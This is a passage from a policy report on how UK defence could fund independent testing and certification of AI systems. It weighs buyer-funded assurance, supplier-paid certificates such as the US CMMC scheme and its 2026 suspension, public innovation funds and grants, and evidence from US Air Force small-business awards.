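The buyer may be the wrong party to control the assurance budget if assurance is the first thing cut when a project runs late. One official told Karner and colleagues that people in defence see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than "running toward delivery". The Pentagon halved the size of its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, saw this as a signal for faster AI adoption without the rigorous checks in place since the 1980s. She also said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the timescales of four recent Pentagon contracts for AI models.

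Cooke would take the choice away from the project manager by ring-fencing the money for tests. That money could not be used to cover a late delivery, so cutting the tests would no longer help the project's budget. CSIS also recommends that the ministry publish the minimum assurance for each JSP 936 risk level and require evidence at every stage of a fast-track contract. A manager who skipped the tests would then struggle to get the next stage approved.

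These rules would protect assurance from project managers, but not from ministers or senior officials. The American testing office was separate from the programmes it examined, but the Pentagon's leaders still cut it. A signed contract with an outside firm might be harder to cut, especially if the ministry had to pay compensation for cancelling it.

A second objection is that a single dominant customer can hold prices down. Once the invented firm has spent £700,000 waiting for its follow-on contract, it cannot get that money back by leaving defence. Any price above its running costs of £50,000 a month is better than no contract. If the ministry knew this and offered £52,000 a month, the firm would need 350 months, or about 29 years, to recover the £700,000. Investors who foresaw such an offer would not fund the firm.

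The available evidence suggests that the ministry has a strong bargaining position. It received 49 tenders for the five DAIC lots, almost ten per lot. The Ministry of Defence award notice lists price as the only award criterion, although this may just be how officials fill in the form, because the notice for QinetiQ's extension, which was not competed, lists the same criterion. Where a contract has only one bidder, special regulations let officials examine the supplier's costs. Civil Service World's *Report flags Ministry of Defence's 24% vacancy rate for commercial roles* gives the ministry's estimate that these rules had cut prices by £313 million. None of this shows that the ministry underpays AI assessors, whose prices are mostly unpublished.

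A firm protects itself best by agreeing the price before it spends the money, and a multi-year contract allows this. Civilian customers also help, because a firm that can send its testers to a bank does not have to accept £52,000. QinetiQ's history suggests that the buyer can also be at a disadvantage. Auditors worried that the company would push prices up because the ministry had no other supplier.

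The same history supports a third objection, that long contracts shut out newcomers. The ministry expects to publish the tender for the successor to QinetiQ's agreement in March 2029, so a rival founded when the agreement began in 2003 will have waited 26 years to bid. Defenders of the agreement can point to its supply chain of 825 companies, 590 of them small or medium-sized, but these numbers don't show how much of the money those companies receive. A small assessor might also have to seek work from a competitor.

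Buyers can offer long contracts to smaller firms. The US Air Force is buying five years of advisory support for its test centre through a contract route for small businesses, according to Diamond Brown, who works in public affairs at one of the centre's sites, though the work is not specific to AI. DAIC tried to widen its choice of suppliers by letting each company bid for no more than two of its five lots. The Ministry of Defence is also collecting details of testing firms for a digital marketplace, according to its *Strategic Test & Evaluation Portfolio (STEP) UK2* (2026), though a listing there would not guarantee orders.

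Contracts for software testing could also be much shorter than QinetiQ's and still solve the funding problem. At a surplus of £25,000 a month, the invented firm needs 28 months to recover its £700,000, so a guaranteed three-year contract would be enough. The ministry could award several of these contracts and start them in different years, giving newcomers regular chances to bid. Under the two-year term planned for the DAIC lots, the firm would be £100,000 short of recovering its money even with a full order book, and would depend on the ministry taking up the option for a third year.

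## The case for making the AI supplier pay

A defence buyer could require AI sellers to have a certificate from an outside assessor before it considers their systems. The seller would then pay for the assessment, as it already pays for its engineers and insurance. This seems fair because the seller profits from the sale, and there are also practical arguments for it.

The developer has most of what an assessor needs, including the training data, the model and knowledge of the faults its engineers found. Developers often withhold this material, but they have a strong reason to share it if they cannot sell without a certificate.

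The developer can also spread the cost over many customers. Suppose a full assessment of the patrol drone's classifier costs £120,000. Of this, £80,000 goes on questions that any customer would ask, such as whether misleading images can fool the software, and £40,000 goes on testing it for one customer's waters and cameras. Five coastal services that each bought the full assessment would spend £600,000 in total. If the developer paid once for the common part and each service paid only for testing in its own conditions, the total would be £280,000. The saving may be smaller for military systems, where less of the work may be common because the results depend heavily on how the system is used.

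Assurance firms lack orders, and a certificate rule would appeal to them mainly because it would make every AI supplier to the ministry a possible customer, without requiring a public budget for assurance. An assessor paid by fifty suppliers would also be much harder to pressure into lowering its prices than one that depends on a single ministry.

### How a certificate becomes a condition of sale

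Certification starts with a standard, a list of requirements specific enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict. An accreditation body then checks that assessors are competent and impartial. The supplier chooses an accredited assessor, agrees a fee and opens its records. If the supplier fails, it fixes the faults and pays for another assessment. Once it passes, it receives a certificate for a fixed term. Finally, the buyer makes the certificate a condition of its contracts.

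Without the standard, assessors have nothing definite to check against. Without accreditation, suppliers can choose the most lenient assessor. Even an accredited assessor may be tempted to please the company that pays it. If the contract doesn't require a certificate, few companies will buy one.

British defence already requires some suppliers to pay for third-party certification of their basic cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate covering precautions such as firewalls, software updates and control over who can log in. For the basic version, a company answers a questionnaire and a certification body checks the answers. A stronger version adds hands-on tests. The company pays for the certificate and must renew it every year. According to CSIS, the Ministry of Defence requires Cyber Essentials for contracts within the scheme's scope.

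Cyber Essentials shows that the ministry can make suppliers buy a certificate, but it is an easier case than AI assurance. The basic version costs a small firm a few hundred pounds and covers precautions that suit almost any office network, whereas an AI assessor has to find out whether a particular model works in a particular place.

### What exists for AI in Britain

Most of the chain is still missing for AI. In its roadmap, the UK government considered certifying the people who do assurance work, certifying the processes they use and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. It excluded the certification of AI products, so the plan will not produce a certificate that the developer could buy for the classifier.

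In June 2026, DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to work on the people side of assurance. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and the other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. The consortium has an initial term of one year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurance work requires, and map the information assessors need from their clients. A certification scheme for individuals would come later, probably starting with AI auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

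Progress so far appears modest. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, written some time after the launch, still describes the code and the skills framework as unfinished, and neither seems to have been published by early December. If the consortium uses its full year, certification of individuals is unlikely to begin before the second half of 2027.

CSIS proposes adding a defence layer to this civilian scheme. An assurance provider with the civilian certificate would be prequalified for defence work, and would then have to meet extra requirements arising from military operations, law and security. DAIC would set those requirements, and DSIT would design the civilian scheme to accommodate them. Assessors would not have to prove the same skills twice.

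Cooke cites Cyber Essentials as a precedent, but a company gets that certificate in order to sell to the ministry, whereas the defence layer would certify the assessors. The ministry would know which assessors to trust, but AI suppliers would not have to hire them. The ministry would have to add that obligation separately, for example by requiring outside evidence for the higher risk ratings in JSP 936.

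AI suppliers can already pay to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. UKAS has been piloting accreditation for the bodies that issue these certificates, and ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes a further standard on those bodies' skills and independence. But the certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so a certified company can still sell a system that performs badly, such as a classifier that misses fishing boats in the rain.

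### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificate

The closest working precedent in defence is the US Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which also concerns cybersecurity rather than AI. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had long required contractors to protect sensitive information, but in 2019 its inspector general found that they did so inconsistently. The Pentagon responded by setting up CMMC in 2020, and simplified it in 2024.

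*Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the scheme's three levels. At Level 1, for the least sensitive information, a company checks itself every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements. Some companies may assess themselves at this level, but those that handle defence-related controlled information must hire an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and the Pentagon's own staff do the assessment. At Levels 2 and 3, a company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

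The Pentagon designed the scheme so that most of the money would come from outside its budget. Contractors pay their assessors, and a private organisation, The Cyber AB, authorises the assessment companies under a contract that costs the department nothing. When commenters asked whether there would be enough assessors, the department replied in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, that the programme relied "by design" on supply and demand in a free market.

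Each assessment company must itself pass a Level 2 assessment by Pentagon staff, and individual assessors need background checks. Anyone who has helped a contractor to prepare must wait three years before assessing it. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined how the Pentagon authorises assessment companies and made ten recommendations. According to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026), the auditors concluded that the Pentagon had not effectively carried out the procedures for checking that these companies were eligible. Buyers who cannot be sure that an assessor was qualified have little reason to rely on its certificate.

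### What an assessment costs

In 2021 the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768 (about £3,000 to £87,000), depending on its type. The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) gave much higher figures of up to about $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself.

The SBA's estimates cover everything a firm spends on compliance, including the security work, while the Pentagon's cover only the assessment. The SBA's two figures differ by $205,200, or 35% of the higher one. This is only a rough guide to what the outside check adds, because the firms in the two groups may differ in other ways and the SBA is an advocate for small businesses. Even so, about two-thirds of the cost that critics attribute to certification would probably remain if firms checked themselves. AI suppliers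 would face a similar split, since a developer has to keep good records and test its own software before an outside assessment is worth buying.

The official estimates do not include the cost of failing. One contractor told ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, that a mock Level 2 assessment alone cost $40,000, and that a company that fails the real assessment has to pay for a second one. The contractor also thought assessors could charge premium prices because there were too few of them.

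Contractors can recover some of this money. On a cost-reimbursement contract, where the government repays a contractor's expenses, American contracting rules generally allow reasonable overheads, and an assessment fee would normally count as one. On a fixed-price contract, the firm has to include the fee in its price and still win the contract. A newcomer is worse off than an existing contractor because it pays for the assessment before it has a defence contract to charge it to.

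### Too few assessors

By December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment companies, and another 28 were at earlier stages. They could draw on 633 certified assessors. Estimates of the number of firms affected vary. GAO puts the defence industry at about 200,000 companies, and Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* cites an official estimate of more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors. Many of these firms would only have to assess themselves.

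Assessors were in severely short supply, though the SBA exaggerated the shortage when it compared more than 120,000 small businesses with "about 100 approved assessors". The hundred are companies with several assessors each, and some of the 120,000 businesses could assess themselves. Some commenters on the 2024 rule expected at least 70,000 firms to need a Level 2 assessment by October 2026. The Pentagon disagreed and expected the whole industry to take seven years to comply.

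Suppose that 70,000 firms did need an outside assessor over those seven years, and that assessors worked in teams of three. The 633 assessors would form 211 teams, and each team would have to complete about 47 assessments a year, or nearly one a week. Because certificates last three years, the load would eventually rise to about 110 assessments a year for each team, or one every two working days, which is surely too little time to assess a firm against 110 requirements.

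Contractors were already queuing for assessments before the certificates became compulsory. In January 2026, one company, IntelliGenesis, could find no slot before March, and the next one after that was in October. In May, Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that experts thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

GAO found that the Pentagon had not assessed the risk of a shortage of assessors or planned for it. Officials said they could waive the requirement if necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose. The market cannot easily fix the shortage in advance either, because training assessors makes sense only if the rule will come into force, and governments hesitate to enforce a rule when there are too few assessors.

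A British rule for AI could start much smaller. If a fifth of the ministry's 400 or so AI initiatives were risky enough to need outside evidence, the 84 specialist firms that DSIT counted would have about one each to assess. The difficulty would be finding assessors with security clearance and access to realistic test sites.

### The suspension of July 2026

The Pentagon began putting CMMC requirements into contracts on 10 November 2025, starting with self-assessments. Outside assessments were to follow a year later, but the Pentagon suspended them on 13 July 2026, four months before they were due. In its official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy that was driving innovative companies out of defence. Regulatory Oversight (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the department also cited severe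 shortages of assessors, and that officials had to remove the requirement from contracts that already contained it.

The security rules still apply, but contractors now assess themselves and government staff check a selection of them. This returns the Pentagon to something like the arrangement its inspector general criticised in 2019. In one industry survey reported by ExecutiveGov, 69% of contractors claimed to comply on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 30% had been through a validated outside check. The survey does not show that the unchecked claims were wrong.

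A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms, and the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for views. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half supported the pause, as might be expected from the companies that would have paid for the assessments. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the outside assessments remained on hold.

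In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, arguing that the department had bypassed the public process for changing rules (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*).

The suspension weakens the claim that a certificate rule gives assessors steady demand. Suppose the invented assurance firm from the earlier examples had hired its £50,000-a-month team when the first phase began, to be ready for the second. By 13 July 2026 it would have spent about £400,000, less any fees from contractors who wanted certificates early. A ministry that suspends a rule may owe the assessor nothing, because the assessor's customers were the suppliers, whereas it may owe compensation if it cancels a contract it signed with the assessor.

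Some demand for CMMC certification has survived the Phase 2 pause. In a survey by Redspin, most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells these assessments, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible because a company that has done most of the work may as well finish it, especially if it expects the rule to return.

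### Auditors for the largest AI developers

Supplier-funded checks are also coming to AI in the United States, though outside defence procurement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

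An Illinois law goes further, requiring large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The developers will presumably pay in both cases, since they must arrange the audits. It is unclear whether either set of audits will cover military use. Even if they do, an auditor who examines how a developer controls its models will not find out whether one of them works on a particular military task. The small company behind the drone's classifier falls outside both schemes.

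### Small suppliers and old certificates

A fixed fee takes a larger share of sales from smaller companies. At the top of the Pentagon's range, an assessment every three years costs about $39,000 a year. That is 3.9% of sales for a company that sells $1 million a year, and 0.004% for one that sells $1 billion. The SBA says that the costs of CMMC led many small firms to leave defence or consider leaving, and GAO also saw this as a risk. Neither says how many firms have left. The danger may be greater for AI, because much of the best work comes from start-ups.

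When a supplier has to pay matters almost as much as how much it pays. Under CMMC, a company must hold the required status when it wins the contract, so every serious bidder has to get it beforehand. If five developers each paid £120,000 for a certificate to compete for one drone contract, they would spend £600,000 in total, and four of them would get no return on the fee unless they could use the certificate elsewhere.

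The ministry could instead ask only the winner for a certificate, before accepting delivery. This would be much cheaper, but the assessment might delay the project. The UK government's roadmap cites a survey of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure technology, in which certification took between six months and a year on average. That is at least twice as long as the ministry's three-month fast track. Many firms opted out because of the cost.

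Certificates also go out of date, especially those for AI. If the developer retrained the classifier every six months, a three-year certificate would describe only the first of the six versions used during its term. Standards go out of date too, and CMMC still uses a 2020 revision of its security standard, although a newer one came out in May 2024. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the reformed scheme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

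CSIS suggests a faster route for updated models. The supplier would need a new full assessment only after a material change, such as a different model architecture or a new area of operation. Retraining on fresh data from the same area would count as routine. The European Defence Agency has pointed out that military AI needs updates too often for a full qualification each time, so some such distinction seems necessary.

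This dividing line could still miss serious faults. Retraining the drone's classifier on winter footage from the same waters would probably count as routine, even if it made the new version worse in July. A better rule might require every new version to pass the assessor's original tests, using pictures the developer has never seen. Once an assessor has collected and labelled the pictures, running a new version through them should cost little. A certificate could lapse automatically if the developer skipped the test. The assessor would also have a small but regular income between full assessments.

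### Who bears the cost in the end

Suppliers may pass the cost of a certificate on to their customers. If every bidder must have one, all their costs rise, and their prices probably will too. The contractor who complained to ExecutiveGov about premium fees expected the customer and the taxpayer to end up paying them.

The ministry's share of the assurance cost depends on who else buys the product. If the developer also sells its classifier to ports and fishing authorities that value the certificate, they will bear part of the cost. A company with many civilian customers may absorb the fee to win a prestigious defence contract. But a ministry that is the only customer for a secret system will probably pay for the whole certificate, and perhaps a profit margin, even though the supplier chooses the assessor.

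## The case for public innovation funds

Someone has to work out how to test the patrol drone before anyone can pay for the test itself. Suppose nobody knows how to measure the effect of salt spray on an image classifier. A firm could develop a way to measure this for £400,000 by hiring boats, building a spray rig and checking its results against real patrols. Ten naval projects would then each save £60,000 by using the finished method instead of improvising their own. Their combined saving of £600,000 would exceed the cost of the research, but no project would pay £400,000 alone to save £60,000.

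The firm could fund the research itself and charge each project £50,000, but it would then have to stop rivals from copying the method. That is difficult because the ministry will trust the results only if the firm explains how the test works, and a competitor could probably use that explanation to repeat it. An innovation fund avoids this problem by paying for the research once and letting everybody use the result.

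This argument is weaker when one organisation gets most of the benefit. The ministry runs all ten projects in the example, so it could pay for the method from a central budget. A fund outside defence makes more sense for methods that ports, coastguards and police forces would also use.

The UK government has tried this on a small scale. In 2024 its Fairness Innovation Challenge gave four teams a little over £500,000 between them to find better ways of checking AI for bias. The teams worked on healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education, but none worked on defence. Their solutions are now public.

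### Seed grants, prizes and what came of them

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) set out an early plan for a much larger programme in *Assuring growth*, the Social Market Foundation paper that put the British opportunity at over £18 billion a year. Both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued that firms were holding back because they did not know what future rules would require or which products customers would want, and because demand was too weak to justify the research.

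Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed spending £10 million of the AI Safety Institute's existing budget on seed grants for early-stage tools, and giving the developers free use of public supercomputers. Another £50 million would go on "pull mechanisms", which pay only for results. These include prizes, milestone payments, and advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product if it meets a specification. They suggested a £10 million prize for techniques that let an auditor prove facts about a model without seeing confidential data. They also wanted a three-year roadmap to mandatory standards for risky uses of AI, which would create demand for the new tools.

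Paying for results protects the taxpayer but moves the risk to the firms. The invented assurance firm, whose team costs £50,000 a month, would spend £700,000 on a method that took 14 months to develop. An even chance of winning a £1 million prize would be worth £500,000 on average, so the firm would enter only if it also expected other sales. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite a NASA contest for lunar landers in which $2 million in prizes drew $20 million of investment. That was good value for NASA, but the competitors needed backers who could afford to lose their money. An advance market commitment would suit a small firm better, because it is close to the binding order that most assurance firms lack, and a lender might accept it as security.

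The government later adopted something like the smaller, grant-giving part of the plan. In March 2025 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, opened a fund that, according to DSIT (2025), would give grants to researchers and non-profits worldwide. The AI Security Institute (2025) set the grants at £50,000 to £200,000 each and also marked the scheme as suitable for small firms. The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund followed in September. Neither scheme is evidence that ministers were acting on the 2024 paper. The government left out the parts of the plan meant to create customers. The £50 million for results does not seem to have appeared, and the 2025 roadmap led to a voluntary code for assurance professionals instead of a timetable for mandatory standards.

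### The £11 million fund and the £10.5 million centre

The roadmap promised that the Innovation Fund would open for applications in spring 2026. It would support new ways of finding and addressing the risks of "high-capability AI systems", a term that fits a large language model better than the drone's small classifier. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the fund as focused on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, which include defence.

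On 21 January 2026, DSIT committed almost the same amount of money to a single organisation when it signed a contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT, or £12.6 million with it, from April 2026 to March 2030. Other organisations could not bid because, according to DSIT, technical factors ruled out competition and left no reasonable alternative to NPL.

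It is unclear whether this contract used up the fund. NPL calls the centre "a cornerstone" of the fund, and the academic Tom Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, describes it as part of the fund. CSIS, however, lists the two sums separately. In July 2026 the OECD still described the £11 million as money the fund would issue, though its analyst may have followed the original announcement. The agenda for techUK's September event included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

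If the centre's money came from the fund, £500,000 is left before VAT, about the size of the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That is enough for four awards of £125,000, each of which would pay the invented firm's team for two and a half months. If VAT counts, the contract is £1.6 million larger than the whole fund. If the centre's money is separate, the full £11 million is still available, enough for 88 awards of that size. The similar sums and NPL's wording make it more likely that the money came from the fund, although the government could have topped up the fund since. As of early December 2026, no open application round or payment from the fund to an assurance firm appears to be public.

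The centre offers firms expertise and support instead of grants. Its contract requires it to help industry develop, validate and verify new assurance products, and to run its own research on how to evaluate AI. This may be a sensible use of public money. NPL specialises in metrology, the science of measurement. A shared way of stating the uncertainty in a test result would help every assessor, but no single customer would buy it, and a grant to one company might produce a tool that only that company can use. Some of the money could also reach firms through subcontracts, as it did when NPL tested facial recognition for the police.

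But advice does not pay firms' salaries, and the centre could do well without any firm gaining a customer. Its published targets include at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total, but not the number of new tests that firms sell or buyers use. Useful methods are probably some way off. In September 2026, five months into the contract, the centre was still asking for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, with a deadline of 9 October.

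### How Advai grew on defence research money

Advai shows what earlier public funding could do for an assurance firm. DASA began funding the company's projects in 2020. According to DASA, Advai first developed ways to fool image- and text-reading software without a human noticing, along with defences against them. It then worked with Dstl on printed patterns that fool image-recognition software, so that a drone might mistake a van for a tree or miss it altogether. Dstl commissioned a second phase of this work directly. Advai now also sells companies independent benchmarking, automated stress tests and live monitoring for weaknesses in their AI.

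Advai later won larger contracts, including work on the AI Model Arena and, in December 2025, the Defence AI Centre's data science lot. The December 2025 contract came at least five years after Advai's first DASA project. DASA's account gives no amounts for the early awards, so the public spending cannot be compared with the company's later earnings.

Advai's funders were unusually close to its eventual customers. DASA and Dstl both belonged to the Ministry of Defence, so the people who saw the first results worked for the organisation that could place the next order. DSIT, which created the Innovation Fund, does not buy military AI, so a firm it paid to develop a test for drones would still have to find a buyer in another department.

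The ministry had a second reason to pay for Advai's early work. A pattern that hides a van from an enemy drone is useful to an army both as camouflage and for testing its own software. A method for measuring the effects of sea spray has no such second use, so DASA might have been less interested in a firm that specialised in it. Advai's success is also weak evidence of how a typical grant turns out, since funders rarely publish case studies of companies that failed.

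### Government as a first customer

DASA has since become part of UK Defence Innovation, which the ministry launched in July 2025 with a ring-fenced budget of £400 million a year. Like DASA, the new body has the advantage of being part of the organisation that does the buying. But its budget has to cover every kind of new military technology, and the ministry does not appear to have reserved any of it for AI assurance.

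NATO runs a comparable scheme, DIANA, for start-ups across the alliance. It has offered companies €100,000 for a first phase and up to €300,000 for a second. The first payment would pay the hypothetical firm's team for less than two months. DIANA's network of test centres may be worth more to an assurance firm than the money, because a newcomer rarely has its own test range or laboratory. As with most British grants, no government has to buy the result.

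Britain's Sovereign AI programme, which backs domestic AI companies, comes closer to providing orders. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced the first competitions of its procurement scheme on 31 August. A public body sets a problem and pays a small company to develop and test a solution. The company keeps its intellectual property and can receive some of the money upfront. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) adds that bidders need no minimum turnover or cash reserves. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most are expected to be between £1 million and £3 million.

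These terms deal with several of the problems that keep small assurance firms out of defence. A £2 million contract would pay the hypothetical team for 40 months, rather than the four covered by its £200,000 pilot, and the firm could still sell its tools elsewhere. One of the first four competitions, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is also closely related to assurance. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for an evidence-based and ideally automated way to judge the risks of a particular AI agent in a particular setting. It favours solutions that many organisations could use, such as those built on open-source software. This preference fits the argument for public funding, but the winner would find it harder to charge for open-source tools.

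By December the scheme had grown to £180 million. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the first two winners on 2 December, and neither is an assurance provider. Arondite, the drone-software company, won £3.1 million to help the armed forces run AI models from many suppliers. Doubleword won £2 million to make running AI models cheaper for the government. Together they received less than 3% of the scheme's money. The government had not yet announced a winner of the AI agents competition, so an assurance firm may still benefit.

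Arondite's contract could create work for assessors without paying for it. Its software is supposed to let the forces swap one AI model for another without replacing the underlying systems, and under JSP 936 each swap should require new tests. The scheme would not pay for these repeated tests, because it covers research, pilots and validation before wider deployment. An assurance firm could use the scheme to build a testing tool, but would need other funding to run the tool each time a model changed.

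A related grant scheme has a similar limit. The Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026) lists trust, integrity and assurance as one focus area and defence and national security as another. But it excludes running costs, and its first £9 million was only for datasets and automated laboratories. The smallest grant was £1 million, and a grant would normally cover no more than half of a commercial applicant's costs. The applicant had to raise the rest privately, so the smallest such project would have needed about £1 million of private money, slightly more than SAIF Autonomy raised in its funding round.

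The fund could cover all eligible costs for applicants that gave up any commercial benefit, provided that access to the result was broad and open. The open-access condition is a problem for assurance. A dataset of labelled ship sightings would be valuable for testing the drone, but not if the classifier's developer could download the pictures and train on them. A laboratory could publish part of the dataset and keep the rest for tests, but it would have to persuade the fund that this still counted as open access. The first round closed in June 2026, and a larger programme of up to £160 million may follow.

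### Paying the users of assurance

Public money can also go to the customer, who then chooses an assessor. For example, the government could offer customers vouchers for half the price of a £120,000 assessment. The £500,000 that may be left in the Innovation Fund would pay for eight vouchers, and assessors would receive £960,000 of work. A new assessor could also gain its first customer reference, which a research grant does not provide.

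Some voucher users would have bought an assessment anyway. If four of the eight would have paid the full price, the vouchers would create only £480,000 of new work, the same amount they cost the government. The vouchers would also do little to develop new methods, because a customer with one drone to test would probably choose an existing method.

In cybersecurity, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has subsidised users by paying for some small organisations, including charities and legal-aid firms, to get help with Cyber Essentials. For AI, the roadmap suggests that the Innovation Fund might pay for trials of new assurance tools at the government's AI Adoption Hubs, alongside the AI systems the tools would check. It also cites a pilot that Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025, which paired assurance providers with organisations using generative AI. Pairing gives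 an assurance firm a customer to learn from, but the firm earns income only if the project is paid.

Vouchers make less sense when the user is the Ministry of Defence. The Treasury would be giving a department money to buy something it could already afford, and a ring-fenced assurance budget would achieve the same with less paperwork. Vouchers might be more useful to police forces, which have smaller budgets and buy separately, or to small suppliers that need a certificate before their first sale.

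### Do small awards lead to orders?

A grant, like a pilot, can end long before any orders arrive. The hypothetical firm might be worse off with a £200,000 grant than with its pilot, because a pilot at least has a customer. The strength of this objection depends on how often research awards lead to sales.

The best evidence comes from the US Air Force, which gives small companies research awards through the national Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Companies start with a small award and can apply for a larger one to build a prototype. The Air Force traditionally asked for specific technologies, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. A first award was worth about $50,000 (£37,000) over three months in an open competition, and $150,000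 over nine months in a conventional one.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. It focused on companies near the cutoff for winning, because better companies are more likely both to win awards and to sell to the military later, which would distort a comparison of all winners with all losers. Evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how far down the ranking the awards went. Companies just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so if those above do better later, the award is a likely reason.

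Winning an open award raised a company's chance of later getting a defence contract outside the SBIR programme by 11.4 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 17% of the whole sample got one. Winning also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 percentage points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on either outcome, even though they were three times as large. They did seem to make companies more likely to win further SBIR awards, which suggests that some firms come to rely on research funding without ever selling a product.

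If the estimate is right, about nine open awards produce one extra company with a defence contract, and those nine first awards cost about $440,000 (£325,000) in total. The true cost is higher, since many winners also received a second award, which averaged about $830,000. The award made no difference to whether the other eight companies got a contract. The objection is therefore correct about most grants, but a fund can still be worthwhile if the one extra company is valuable enough.

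Howell and colleagues think the first award helps companies show that the military has a use for their technology, which then persuades investors. The awards probably did not work by keeping companies alive until an order came, since an open award would pay the invented firm's team for about three weeks. Howell and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the results when the Air Force raised the award to $75,000 in one round, and the much larger second awards had no measurable effect of their own. An open award also required the company to explore its idea with a part of the Air Force that might buy it. This evidence supports the view that assurance firms need customers more than capital, although the prospect of a second award may have encouraged investors too.

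The orders also came fairly soon. The results were similar when the researchers counted only the first 12 or 24 months after the award decision. In one case, a company developing drone-launched rockets won $50,000 in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract two months later. The larger contract may well have been under discussion already, so this example is weak evidence of what the award achieved, and the comparison around the cutoff is much better.

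Open competitions attracted younger companies and more companies from places such as Silicon Valley, and these companies might have done well under any scheme. But among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before entering an open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. The difference in applicants therefore does not seem to explain the result. The effect was also larger among companies outside aerospace and defence, which is encouraging for assurance firms because many of them sell the same skills to banks and hospitals.

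The published significance level implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 21 points, so it might take five awards or fifty to produce one more company with a contract. The later contract did not have to be for the technology that the award had funded, and the main results do not show whether it was large enough to sustain the company. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force. The Small Business Technology Council, an industry group, complained that an early draft did not compare the open awards with the successful traditional programme (SBTC, 2022), but the later version makes that comparison.

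It is also unclear how well the findings would carry over to British AI assurance. The Pentagon spends more on research and development than any other organisation, so a company that impresses one part of it has many other possible customers there. About half of the winners' later contracts came from outside the Air Force. A British assurance firm has far fewer possible customers. Most companies in the study were also presumably selling technology that somebody in the Air Force wanted to use, whereas an assessor looks for faults in a system that somebody already wants to buy.

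Open competitions may not suit every kind of assurance research either. Contracts, investment and patents measure a company's own success, but the argument for public funding rests on benefits to everyone else. If the ministry needs all its assessors to measure the effect of sea spray in the same way, it has to specify the problem and publish the answer, even if the company that does the research never makes another sale. NPL's centre is well placed to do that kind of work. For tools that a firm hopes to sell, a British fund could copy the Air Force's most useful condition at little cost by asking each applicant to name a project team that wants the test and has the budget for it.

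## The case for shared test facilities

A firm that has developed a good test still needs somewhere to run it. Testing the patrol drone requires secure computers, fresh test pictures, a simulator for rare or dangerous conditions, and a stretch of sea with boats on it. Few assurance firms could afford all this, and those that could would seldom use it. If each test takes two weeks, a firm with four customers a year pays for its facility all year but uses it for only eight weeks.

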